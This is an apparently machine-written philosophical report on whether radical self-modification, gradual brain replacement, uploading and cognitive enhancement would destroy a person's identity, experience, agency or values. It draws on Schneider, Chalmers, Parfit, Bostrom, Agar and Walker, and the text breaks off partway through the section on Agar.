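# Would Radical Self-Modification Cost Posthumans Their Values or Their Agency?

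## What radical self-modification is and what it could destroy

Radical self-modification means deliberately remaking one's own mind on a scale that no drug, surgery or schooling has yet reached. Some philosophers and futurists think a large enough change would leave an automaton, a being that copes with the world as well as its human predecessor, or far better, but lacks what made the earlier life worth having. Others think a mind can change enormously and keep what matters, or even gain more of it.

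The word "automaton" has two senses in this debate. In the first, an automaton behaves capably but has no consciousness, or felt experience. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), the philosopher of mind Susan Schneider describes how someone might become one. If microchips cannot support consciousness, a person who replaced the parts of their brain that produce it with microchips would end their life as a conscious being, though something with their memories and manners would carry on. In the second sense, an automaton may feel a great deal but does not act for reasons of its own. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'*, a review of a book by the environmental writer Bill McKibben, uses the word this way for a child whose parents have chosen its traits in advance, and who might love music without having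 chosen to.

### The kinds of change

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, a critic of the more ambitious proposals, distinguishes moderate from radical enhancement. In his definitions, which Blackford (2021) quotes in *Destiny and Desire*, moderate enhancement improves significant abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings, and radical enhancement improves them to levels that greatly exceed it. Drinking coffee to concentrate before an exam is a moderate enhancement, while gaining the ability to memorise a whole library in an afternoon would be a radical one. A radically enhanced person would dramatically surpass Agar's benchmarks, which are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years. Agar accepts that the border is vague, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Blackford remarks that people could argue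 about whether a drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds counts as radical, but not about a device that let someone run like a cheetah.

A posthuman is a possible future being whose basic capacities so exceed those of present humans that it is no longer clearly human. The definition in Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) is less demanding. It requires only one "general central capacity" that goes far beyond what any current human could attain without new technology. The three capacities he lists are healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion. By this definition, a 170-year-old woman with the health of a thirty-year-old would be posthuman even if she thought and felt exactly as her neighbours do. The fear of automatons mostly concerns changes to cognition and emotion.

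Self-modification means deliberately altering one's own mind, including one's abilities, feelings, desires or ways of deciding. Someone who sees a therapist to get rid of a fear of flying is modifying themselves, though not radically. Parents who select genes for an embryo are not modifying themselves, because the mind they alter is not their own. Uploading means transferring a mind to a computer, either by copying the brain or by gradually replacing it. The closest everyday comparison, though imperfect, is replacing a computer. The owner can copy every file to a new machine and leave the old one running, or swap the old machine's components until none of the originals remain.

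### Four losses

A change of this size could end the person's existence. It could also destroy their experience, their agency (the capacity to act for reasons they weigh and accept as their own), or their values, in particular their final values, the things they want for their own sake. These losses are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the other three, so each needs a separate argument.

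Schneider uses a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to show how a person could be lost even if their values and agency survived. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to scan his brain and transfer the pattern to an android body. The android wakes with Jake's memories and plans, but Jake climbs out of the scanner as ill as before and goes to live out his days in a colony on the moon. When he dies there, the android will still be on Earth, conscious, deliberating as Jake did and caring about what he cared about, but it will not be Jake. Schneider argues that only one of the two can be Jake, and that it is the man on the moon, because he follows a continuous path through space and time from the Jake who entered the laboratory. Patternists, who hold that a person is the computational pattern a brain runs, have to say that both are Jake, which is a serious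 problem for a theory of what makes someone the same person.

Experience alone might be lost if Schneider's microchips did everything the tissue they replaced did except produce feelings. Overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character would still link the earlier person to the later one. Philosophers call this psychological continuity, and many of them think survival consists in it. The being would still compare reasons, act on them and work for the same causes as before. This is the most disputable of the four separations, because anyone who doubts that a thing without feelings can value anything, or accept a reason as its own, will expect agency and values to be lost along with experience.

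In *Design-a-kid*, McKibben (2003) examines agency through the example of a child whose parents have engineered it to be pious. Gregory Stock, an advocate of human genetic engineering at UCLA, had suggested that devout parents might like this option. The child feels and values its devotion, but McKibben argues that its faith is obedience to "the proteins coursing through your cortex" and that its free will has been overpowered if not eliminated. Salon (2003) quotes a blunter version of the argument, in which the engineered person is the one "left without any choice at all".

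As stated, the argument would also apply to ordinary children, because no child chooses the genes behind its temperament. McKibben partly answers this by saying that children can rebel against their upbringing and patients can stop taking Prozac, whereas an engineered protein never stops acting. But the same is true of inherited genes. The argument therefore needs the further premise that engineering could fix a trait so firmly that no later doubt would change it, and a mere tendency towards devotion would not be that firm. The loss is clearer in a case of self-modification, where a believer who is tired of doubting has a surgeon remove her capacity for doubt. She survives the operation, feels as much as ever, and keeps exactly the same creed, but she can no longer hold it for reasons that she could weigh and find inadequate.

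Values can fade without any technology. *Parfit and the Russians* quotes a case from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. Because his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. If he does later ask, he will be conscious, reason well and be, by ordinary standards, the man she married, but he will have lost his ideals. The young man, however, tells his wife that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who asks for release as somebody else. People who care deeply about their values tend to describe losing them as a kind of death, and it takes some care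 to tell when they mean it literally.

### Whose values decide

The husband and wife could agree on every fact about the estate and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. The young socialist's values would lead him to see the change as a betrayal, while the values he holds as a middle-aged landowner would lead him to see it as a lucky escape from youthful folly. Agar builds this shift in values into his definition of a transformative change, which is one that alters a person's mental or physical characteristics so as to warrant a significant change in how that person evaluates experiences, beliefs or achievements. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes the resulting puzzle as a choice between the preferences a person has now and those the same person will have after the experience.

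Neither the earlier values nor the later ones are enough on their own to judge whether a change is a loss. If only the earlier values count, any change in final values is a loss almost by definition, and growing up is a disaster for a child who loves toys. If only the later values count, hardly any change can be a loss, because whoever rewrites a mind can also make it glad of the change, as when a child engineered for piety thanks its parents.

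Much of the dispute over posthuman life comes from switching between these standards. Bostrom describes a person in the early stages of enhancement who gives up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone and write a first novel, and who replaces weekends talking about football in the pub with new friends and subjects that "now seem" more significant. Bostrom writes that this life has improved by any reasonable criteria. Perhaps it has, but the word "now" brings in the later standard, and the old friends might disagree. By a 170th birthday, the same person has invented new art forms and taken up a language for thoughts that no unaugmented human could think. Bostrom separates two objections that critics could raise at this point. The first is that posthuman lives would be worse than human lives. The second grants that they might be as good or better, but denies that it would be good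 for us to become posthuman. A posthuman's report of being happy is relevant to the first objection but does not answer the second.

Agar answers the puzzle by keeping to human standards, arguing that a species may properly value things that have no value for another species. Blackford doubts that humans share a rich enough set of values to supply those standards, and adds that chafing at human limits may itself be a human trait. Blackford also finds no objective cosmic purpose that could settle the matter. People are left to choose by the values they have at the time, but these usually include some willingness to change. People become parents, doctors or soldiers knowing that their priorities will shift, and the philosopher Agnes Callard calls such deliberate growth into new values aspiration. An aspiring doctor can watch other doctors, but Blackford argues that radical enhancement offers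 nobody to watch and so is closer to a risky adventure, which people should approach in moderate steps, taking stock after each.

That advice is sensible for avoiding sudden disaster. It protects less well against gradual drift, because people would judge each change by the values they held at the time. They could welcome every step and still end up with a result their original selves would have hated.

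The choice of standard can decide a dispute about values, and often one about agency, but it matters much less to disputes about survival or experience. A philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no experience, would still say it was delighted with the modification, so its saying so would be no evidence that it experienced anything.

### From Bernal to the transhumanists

All of these worries appear in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, a short book from 1929 in which J. D. Bernal, then a young Cambridge scientist, forecast that people would one day rebuild their own bodies and minds. In what Bernal calls a fable, a person spends 60 to 120 years in the flesh and then lives on as a brain in a short cylinder, connected to instruments and mechanical limbs. Brains later join into compound minds that share memories and outlive their members. Bernal supposed that synthetic parts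 could replace brain cells without breaking the continuity of consciousness, but that eventually "consciousness itself may end or vanish". Close communication between minds would impair the ego, and people would control their feelings deliberately, calling up whichever one suited the task. As for the people who stayed behind, Bernal thought that scientific rulers might keep them in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". A newspaper notice of the book, *The Man of the Future*, described a humanity that had lost its body, most of its desires and its separate individuality.

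Bernal gave something like this scheme about an even chance and admitted that he felt distaste when imagining it. He also saw the problem of judging it by both present and future standards. He thought the programme must look pointless now, but an educated Athenian might not have thought modern civilisation worth the trouble either, and "becoming different we desire something new". He also considered that the species might split into "humanizers", who would perfect ordinary human life, and "mechanizers", who would leave it.

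The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the belief that humanity can transcend itself. An organised movement followed decades later. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. According to *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, transhumanists want enhancement technologies to be widely available and individuals to have broad discretion over their use. Some want to alter motives as well as abilities. McKibben reports a 1999 speech in which More proposed to "reshape our motivational patterns and emotional responses". Transhumanists call their opponents bioconservatives, who include Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and McKibben. Bioconservatives fear that enhancement could lead to a debased posthuman state, and often argue for broad bans. Agar supports moderate enhancement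 but opposes radical enhancement.

Because no human being has yet undergone radical enhancement, the evidence consists of argument, analogy with changes that people do go through, and clinical experience with patients whose brains doctors have altered. *Transhumanist Values* compares us to chimpanzees, which cannot understand human ambitions or philosophies, and suggests that we may be just as unable to picture a posthuman life from the inside. If so, neither advocates nor critics of enhancement can tell by imagining such a life whether it would be empty.

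This report applies the claim to eight cases. The first three involve changes to a mind's material and powers (a brain replaced part by part, a person made far more intelligent, and an expert who no longer needs consciousness). The next three involve changes in desire and decision (a pill that alters wants, an agent that can rewrite any part of itself, and moral enhancement together with a machine that prevents wrongdoing). The seventh, the only clinical case, concerns patients who receive electrical stimulation of the brain. The eighth concerns a population of competing uploaded minds rather than a single mind.

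## A brain replaced part by part

In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik describe someone who becomes a machine without taking a drastic step. In 2025 this technology lover buys a mobile internet connection for the retina, and then neural circuitry that enlarges working memory. From 2040 nanotechnology lengthens their life, and they keep buying enhancements. By 2060 these small alterations have made them posthuman. They can connect ideas in ways they couldn't before, and unenhanced people, or "naturals", now seem to them intellectually disabled. Over the next two centuries their mental operations gradually move to the cloud. By 2250 they run on silicon, and the only real difference between them and an artificial intelligence of standard design is that they were once human.

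Did the buyer of 2025 cease to exist, and if so, when? The story combines several changes that could happen separately. The retinal connection alters very little. By 2060 the buyer's powers and sympathies have changed a great deal, although much of the original brain may still be alive. By 2250 the brain is gone, and the mind that replaced it may not be in one place. People who agree that the buyer no longer exists in 2250 could still disagree by almost two hundred years about when the buyer died. Those who think the buyer survived could disagree about whether the survivor feels anything.

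### Four theories of what a person is

Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, considers an earlier version of the story under four theories of personal identity, which try to explain what makes someone the same person over time. Transhumanists generally favour patternism, a form of the psychological continuity theory. On this theory the material is irrelevant, so replacing neurons with silicon is harmless in itself, and only a break in the pattern could kill the buyer. Schneider finds it hard to say what would count as a break. Erasing a whole childhood would, and repairing the ordinary wear of ageing cells would not, but she is unsure about adding a memory chip for law school, gaining a new sense such as echolocation, or deleting the memories of a bad relationship. Most of the steps towards 2250 are more like these uncertain cases.

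The theory also has an old logical problem. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid imagined a schoolboy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows into an officer who remembers the flogging, and ends as a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If people are whoever they remember being, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general. This is a contradiction, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. The usual fix is to require only an unbroken chain of overlapping links. The general then counts as the same person as the boy, and the buyer, who in each year remembers the year before, also remains the same person. But two people at opposite ends of a chain may then count as one person while sharing no memory, belief or aim.

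Others hold that a person is a material thing. The strictest version, that people are the matter that composes them, fails because that matter is constantly replaced. Schneider quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's remark that even neurons exchange all their molecules within a month, so on this view nobody would survive more than a few months. Animalism is more defensible. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* (Wagner, 2022) defines it as the view that a person lasts for as long as biological continuity does. An animalist can allow that the buyer is alive in 2060, with a mind that old friends would not recognise, because the organism is still there, but must deny that the buyer survives to 2250. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Schneider calls this danger "brain drain". She imagines a shop selling a package named Merge,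 which transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years and would kill the customer if the self depends on a working brain.

Believers in a soul, or non-physical mind, need not oppose any of this, since a soul might stay with a body through any amount of rewiring. On their theory, there is a definite fact about whether the buyer survives, because the soul is either present in 2250 or absent, but the theory offers no way to find out which. Some philosophers follow Hume and the Buddha in thinking that no self lies beneath the stream of impressions. If they are right, there is nobody to survive or die. The buyer might still want to add a superior intelligence to the universe, but could not sensibly do so in order to live longer.

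### Copies

A replica can be exactly like a person without being that person. Parfit, in *The unimportance of identity*, calls the first relation qualitative identity and the second numerical identity. Patternism goes wrong by conflating the two, as the case of Jake Sullivan and his android suggested. Schneider adapts another case from Parfit, in which an astronaut in 2080 enters a machine that scans and destroys the brain and sends its pattern to a distant planet, where engineers build a new brain from it. She argues that the astronaut dies. If the machine had spared the original brain, the person on the planet would be only a replica, like Jake's android. Whether the original survives on Earth cannot change who the person on the planet is, so that person is a replica even when the original is dead.

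In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) gives a similar argument about BioDave, who keeps the original brain, and DigiDave, the upload. One possible reply is that a person survives as their closest continuer, so that DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone, but this makes a person's survival depend on what happens to someone else. Chalmers prefers to treat the case as fission, in which Dave survives as both successors but is strictly identical to neither. He is inclined to be optimistic about scanning that destroys the brain, but he would hesitate before undergoing it. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation into new matter, and 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

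Schneider and Mandik disagree about a bolder defence, which holds that minds are abstract in the way that stories are. Mandik points out that a thousand printed copies of a novel contain only one story. If minds are like this, scanning Jake produces a second copy but no second mind. Schneider replies that thoughts can't be abstract, because they take time, have effects and happen in a place, and abstract things never change, cause nothing and have no location. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects, and that Chalmers's argument for it is unsound because he does not treat them as abstract.

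Schneider thinks the objection also applies to the buyer of 2025, who never enters a scanner. Suppose a doctor replaces 1 per cent of a patient's neurons at each visit with silicon ones that compute the same things. After the first visit, the patient is clearly the same person. After the last, the patient consists entirely of new matter, like the replica on the planet, and so is someone else. Some percentage in between would have to be fatal, which is absurd, so she concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism. Chalmers uses the same figures to argue that the patient survives. If replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month never turns him into another person, then he is still Dave after a hundred months.

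They differ over whether the doctor's last patient resembles the replica in the way that matters. Both are made of new matter, but that cannot be the relevant resemblance, because ordinary metabolism supplies new matter too. A series of working brains, each developed from the one before, connects the last patient to the original one, while no such series connects the replica to the astronaut. Chalmers suggests that opponents of scanning could argue that these intermediate stages make the difference. Most people already reason this way about ships. They think a ship remains the same ship when its owners replace its planks one at a time, but they would not say that of a duplicate built from scratch. So it is consistent to refuse the scanner and accept the doctor. The buyer's migration to the cloud is a harder case, because the mind eventually leaves the skull.

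### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, denied that the question "would it still be me?" must have a definite answer or matter greatly. His best-known argument uses a case of fission, in which surgeons place the two halves of a woman's brain in two bodies and both patients wake with her memories and character. They are two people, so they cannot both be her, and neither has a better claim to be her than the other. Yet she has hardly suffered what people fear in death. If only one patient had woken, everyone would have said that she had survived, and it would be odd if she died because the second transplant also worked.

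Parfit concluded that people have reason to care about something other than identity, which he called Relation R. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, describes it as a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering last year's holiday or still meaning to finish a book, and continuity consists of chains of these links. Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, stressed that Relation R, unlike identity, can hold between one person and two successors and can vary in strength.

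This helps a good deal when only the material changes. "Any cause" includes a silicon one, so if the chips sustain the buyer's memories, intentions and character, there is no need to ask when the buyer died. It helps much less when character changes as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the buyer keeps 98 per cent of their memories, aims and traits from each year to the next, and that the losses fall at random. After sixty years about 30 per cent of the original stock remains, and after 225 years about 1 per cent. The chain is unbroken, and no year was worse than any other, but almost nothing connects the first year directly to the last. Parfit accepted the consequences of such weak connections, holding in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that someone's distant future may belong to a "later self", whom earlier promises bind less tightly.

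His view therefore offers limited comfort to someone deciding in 2025 whether to begin. They can stop asking whether the being of 2250 will be them, but they still have to ask how much of what they care about in their own future will be there. Very old people also share little with the toddlers they once were, and nobody considers that a kind of death, but toddlers don't have to decide whether to grow up.

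*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* uses Parfit's work against advocates of enhancement. It argues that wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if identity is a further fact beyond a person's physical and psychological characteristics, because only then does survival matter. But believing that one could become posthuman through uploading or neural prostheses makes sense only if identity is nothing more than a pattern of such characteristics. Advocates therefore need two incompatible views of identity. The first half of the argument seems too quick. In *Is personal identity what matters?*, Parfit (2007) held that psychological connectedness and continuity matter in the way people usually think survival does. His followers can therefore want posthuman lives that are strongly connected to their present ones, though they would have little reason to want the life at the end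 of Schneider and Mandik's story.

### Walker's identity objection

Advocates often defend enhancement as part of a person's right over their own body, a defense that depends heavily on whether that person survives the change. In *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, the philosopher Mark Walker (2008) takes the problem from Aristotle, who asked whether we should wish for our friends to become gods. A friend who became a god would no longer be the person for whose sake we had wished it, so Aristotle thought we should wish our friends only the goods of a human being. Similarly, a person's right to enhance themselves covers only changes they would survive. If radical enhancement replaces them with somebody else, they have consented only to their own death, and the new person has not consented to anything.

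Walker thought that scientists could already try to raise intelligence either by implanting fetal neurons in the neocortex of a healthy adult or by altering the genes that control brain growth in an embryo. The first method seems easier to defend because an adult can volunteer. But if the identity objection is right, that advantage disappears whenever the experiment raises intelligence enormously, because both methods would then create a person who never agreed to it.

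He offers several answers, though only as hints. The first challenges the idea that people must remain *Homo sapiens* to remain themselves. He imagines a patient with a flesh-eating disease whom Martian scientists keep alive by replacing each part, eventually including the neurons, with a device that does the same job. Everyone who knows the patient finds them unchanged. He then suggests that Aristotle's example persuades us partly because we picture the friend becoming a god in an instant. If someone grew wiser imperceptibly over decades, we would be no more inclined to say that they had ceased to exist than we are when an infant becomes an adult. He adds that even a sudden change might be harmless, and imagines a people whose two-day-old babies turn overnight into adults with full command of their language and culture. Critics might object that these babies follow a natural programme and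 posthumans would not. He replies that people already shape who they are by choosing their education and friends.

The Martian patient is a good case for thinking that material is unimportant, but every Martian part does exactly what the old part did, whereas enhancements are meant to change what a person can do. The appeal to gradual growth is weaker. Walker takes it as obvious that nobody could survive being turned into a bacterium. If surgeons did this over forty years, simplifying the patient so slowly that the family never noticed a difference from one day to the next, the patient would still not survive. So slowness cannot be what allows an infant to survive becoming an adult. The infant probably survives because the child's abilities and attachments develop into the adult's, each stage building on the last. Some enhancements might work like that, while others would replace the person's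 existing abilities and attachments.

Wagner distrusts arguments from cases that conflict with the facts of human life. Our concept of a person developed in a world where people do not divide or teleport, and intuitions about worlds where they do may not apply to ours. Reid's officer case avoids this objection, because people really do forget. Wagner is concerned with medical ethics, for example whether a patient with advanced Alzheimer's is still bound by instructions they signed when well. The objection is weaker when the subject is posthumans themselves, though it is still a reason to distrust confident verdicts about them. Wagner also cites research on embodied cognition, which holds that a person's psychology depends on the whole body, not just the brain. If that is right, a move to the cloud would alter the buyer's mind even if every neuron had a perfect substitute.

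### Whether experience would survive

A theory of identity does not show whether the being of 2250 feels anything. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that a change of material, at least, would not extinguish qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. He defends a principle of organizational invariance, which states that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has the same experiences. Functional organisation is the way the next state of each part of a system causally depends on the present states of all the parts and on inputs from outside. The grain must be fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and in a brain the level of neurons probably suffices.

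The argument starts by assuming the opposite, that a robot made of silicon has exactly Chalmers's functional organisation but feels nothing. Between Chalmers and the robot there could be a series of beings. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron, receiving the same signals and sending out the same responses. In the second, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons are left. All of these beings behave alike. At the start of the series, Chalmers is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. By the end, none of this feels like anything, so somewhere in between, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade away.

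If conscious experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch it all off, and putting the neuron back could switch it on again. Chalmers thinks this would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know. If experience faded instead, someone halfway along the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see tepid pink where the man sees bright red, and would feel only the mildest twinge of a headache. But because his functional organisation is the same, Joe would still exclaim at the vivid uniforms, complain about his head and believe what he says. He would be conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels. Some blind patients make a similar mistake when they insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which case the robot is conscious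 too.

The philosopher John Searle had described a different possibility, in which the patient knows they are going blind and listens in horror as their own voice reports seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that this horror would need some basis in the patient's brain. But the remaining neurons work as they always did, and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did, so there is nowhere for the horror to occur.

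A second argument concerns whether silicon experience would be the same kind as ours. If the robot sees blue where the man sees red, and his brain is replaced with silicon a tenth at a time until it matches the robot's, at least one replacement must change the colour noticeably. The silicon circuit for that step could be installed in the man's head beside his own tissue, with a switch between the two. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple on his desk looks blue instead of red, or red again. But his functional organisation stays the same, so he does not start, remark on it or even think that anything has happened. Chalmers considers this even harder to believe than Joe's predicament, because the man is paying full attention while the colours change. The circuit must be fairly small, since switching half a brain might create a new person with no earlier colour to compare.

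Chalmers claims only that his conclusion is plausible under the actual laws of nature, not that he has proved it. Both arguments depend on the premise that a rational and attentive mind cannot be badly wrong about its own experience. We believe this because of what we know of ordinary brains, and a sceptic can reply that it might not hold for a brain half full of chips.

Schneider and Mandik challenge an earlier step. They leave open whether silicon can support consciousness, but if it cannot, they doubt that a chip could have all the effects of the tissue it replaced. Other parts of the brain would register the loss, as they do after some injuries, and the functional organisation would change. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that organisational invariance is compatible with this, because the laws of nature may allow only neurons and similar cells to realise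 the organisation that consciousness requires. Chalmers agrees that if silicon could not do a neuron's job, his principle would not apply to silicon brains.

Schneider and Mandik have only a slight positive reason to doubt that silicon can support consciousness. Carbon forms stronger bonds than silicon and a far greater variety of compounds, so astrobiologists think it is better suited to life, and they suggest that this chemical difference might also matter for consciousness. They propose no mechanism, so this is only an analogy. It carries weight because, in the worst case, everyone uploads, human beings become automatons in the first sense, and only nonhuman animals still feel anything. Schneider and Mandik describe two opposite attitudes to that risk. A cautious person would refuse chips until someone had confirmed that they preserve consciousness. Mandik has described the alternative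 as "metaphysical daring", a bet that mind and identity will survive the transfer. He observes that the daring may outnumber the cautious because they make more copies of themselves, and this would happen even if they had lost the bet.

Replacing part of a brain might settle whether silicon can support conscious experience. Surgeons would replace a small region that some part of experience depends on, such as vision, with a silicon chip and ask the patient what had changed. If the chip did not support visual experience, Schneider and Mandik expect the patient to report a loss or at least to behave oddly, as people do after some brain injuries. One failure might only mean that engineers had designed the chip badly, but many years of failure by good engineers would be evidence, though not conclusive, that silicon cannot support experience.

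Success would be harder to interpret, because a patient whose chip perfectly reproduced the tissue's outputs would, like a zombie, give the same report whether or not experience had survived. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the procedure, which Schneider later named the Chip Test, has an "audience problem". The people who need the test worry that a system might behave properly but lack experience because it has the wrong architecture, and the same worry gives them reason to doubt a favourable result. In Daily Nous' *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, Schneider recommends a toolkit of tests. Chalmers predicts that doubt will fade anyway once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally. He may well be right, but that consensus wouldn't settle whether those people are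 conscious, since a society of zombies would reach it too.

### What small steps can preserve

Even if Chalmers's argument about experience succeeds completely, it covers only a brain in which each new part does exactly what the old part did. The buyer of 2025 pays for parts that do more, so the argument does not guarantee that the buyer's experience will survive the upgrade. Extra working memory changes the brain's functional organisation on the first day, and by 2060 that organisation is unlike any unenhanced human's. In such a brain, experience could fade without leaving anyone in Joe's absurd position. Chalmers points out that experience fades whenever people fall asleep, which is not mysterious because their functioning changes at the same time. An enhancement could similarly reroute a task so that it no longer involved the experience that used to accompany it. Schneider argues separately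 that sufficient expertise would make consciousness unnecessary.

Chalmers discusses enhancement only as a question of survival. He thinks it reasonable to say that the original person survives if engineers overhaul a mind one component at a time until it has a wholly different architecture, provided every stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. That follows from any theory that requires continuity only between neighbouring stages, and the person could survive in this sense even if the last stage shared none of the first one's aims. Slowness itself also matters little in his reasoning. He accepts replacement over years and finds no difference in principle between years and hours, or between hours and minutes. What matters is continuous consciousness and the links between stages, which a fast process could have and a slow one could lack.

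Slowness still has practical uses. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, presents moderate enhancement as a non-radical path to radical enhancement. Such a path leaves room for the stocktaking that Blackford recommends, but has the same weakness against gradual drift in values. Chalmers would happily upload gradually if the alternative were staying in an increasingly slow biological body. Schneider told Horgan that she would keep to slow, biological enhancements to be safe. After a few hundred years of being herself, though, she might long for a change and go ahead knowing that it could end her existence.

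## A person made far more intelligent

Even if the buyer of 2025 survives every upgrade and still has feelings, the bargain could be a bad one. A simpler case is that of a happily married woman of forty who rereads Jane Austen every winter and is offered a safe treatment. It would make her far more intelligent than anyone has ever been, and she would remain the same person. Bostrom thinks she could have good reason to take it for her own sake. Agar thinks taking it would probably be a mistake, even if she were delighted afterwards.

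### Bostrom's case for wanting more

Bostrom defends two claims: that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He sets aside cost, danger and the effects on society. He does not offer a strict deduction, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People already want to be healthier, think better and feel more fully, and they go to great trouble and expense to do so.
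2. People near the top of the human range, who are best placed to judge a further gain, want one at least as much as others do.
3. What well-placed judges want is evidence, though not proof, of what is valuable.
4. It would be odd if further gains stopped being valuable exactly where the human range happens to end.
5. Gains large enough to make someone posthuman could therefore be very valuable in themselves.
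6. A person could make such gains and keep their identity and most of their commitments, so the gains could be good for that person.

The evidence is best for health. Bostrom cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 40.8 per cent would not give up any time in their current state for a shorter life in excellent health, and another 27.8 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. Bostrom trusts people living such a life over younger people who may find it hard to want, just as he trusts paraplegics who find their lives worth living over able-bodied people who say they would rather die. If healthy people of 90 and 91 are right to want another healthy year, there is no obvious age at which the wish becomes a mistake.

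For cognition, Bostrom relies on anecdote and personal observation. Talented people seem at least as eager to improve as everyone else. Money and fame might explain this, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints, and guesses that the most gifted would still work at least as hard at their talents as the others. Greater musical understanding seems to matter at least as much to a musician as to a beginner, whereas a hundred dollars matters less to a millionaire than to a pauper. He notes, however, that some people may have become very good at something because they had an unusually strong desire to. Their wish for more would then reflect an old inclination rather than any special knowledge of what more would be like.

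Emotion is the hardest of the three, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Bostrom starts from changes that people already try to make in themselves, such as hating less or overcoming a phobia. He also suspects there are valuable feelings that no human brain can produce. Adults may understand posthuman emotions no better than children understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love.

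To connect what people want with what is valuable, Bostrom uses a dispositional theory of value. On this theory, something is valuable for a person if and only if that person would value it if they were perfectly rational, perfectly informed and perfectly acquainted with it. *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (Hughes and Bostrom 2007) contains separate letters answering an article by Agar. In his letter, Bostrom gives the philosopher David Lewis's version of the theory, which is roughly that a value is something a person would desire to desire under such conditions. The extra "desire" excludes mere cravings, since someone fully acquainted with heroin might want it but wish they didn't. Value depends on a person's own dispositions in this theory, but some things the Austen reader cannot yet imagine may already be values for her.

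Bostrom also tells a story about a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees vast plains, forests and sea, and suggests that so much land probably holds great riches. Posthumans could likewise live in far more ways than humans can, so it would be surprising if human lives already included all the best ones. This is a good reason to think that some posthuman lives would be excellent, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to become posthuman, because the wider range of lives will also include bad ones. It is a better reason to explore posthuman ways of living than to commit to one.

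A life can be good without being good for a particular person to acquire. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, but turning Bloggs into Haydn would obliterate Bloggs's memories, goals and personality. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman need not be like that, and he lists seven conditions under which the case for survival would be strongest:

- The change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones.
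- It happens gradually.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- The new capacities leave room to exercise the old ones from time to time.
- The person keeps their memories and many of their basic desires.
- They keep many of their relationships.
- The change fits the story they tell about their own life.

He does not insist on all seven, since nobody asks as much of emigration or religious conversion.

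Some of these conditions would be hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* says that biomedical enhancements improve particular capacities, not whole persons, so they involve trade-offs. Bostrom's own saxophonist drifts away from old friends early in the process, which is already somewhat at odds with the condition about relationships.

### Agar on what she would lose

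Bostrom admits one kind of exception. Mr Bloggs is deeply committed to Mrs Bloggs, and one of her central wishes is that he not become posthuman, so becoming posthuman could be bad for him, whatever else he gained. Bostrom regards this as unusual, because a posthuman could keep most commitments and would keep many of them more reliably. If Agar is right, many married people are in a similar position even when their spouses don't object, because enhancement could change how much the marriage matters to the enhanced partner.

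The argument begins with Agar's species-relativism, the view that different species may properly value different things. He adds, in a passage from *Humanity's End* (2010) quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), that radically enhanced people would probably no longer belong to our species. If both claims are true, what makes a posthuman's life good for the posthuman may be worth nothing to the human deciding whether to become one.

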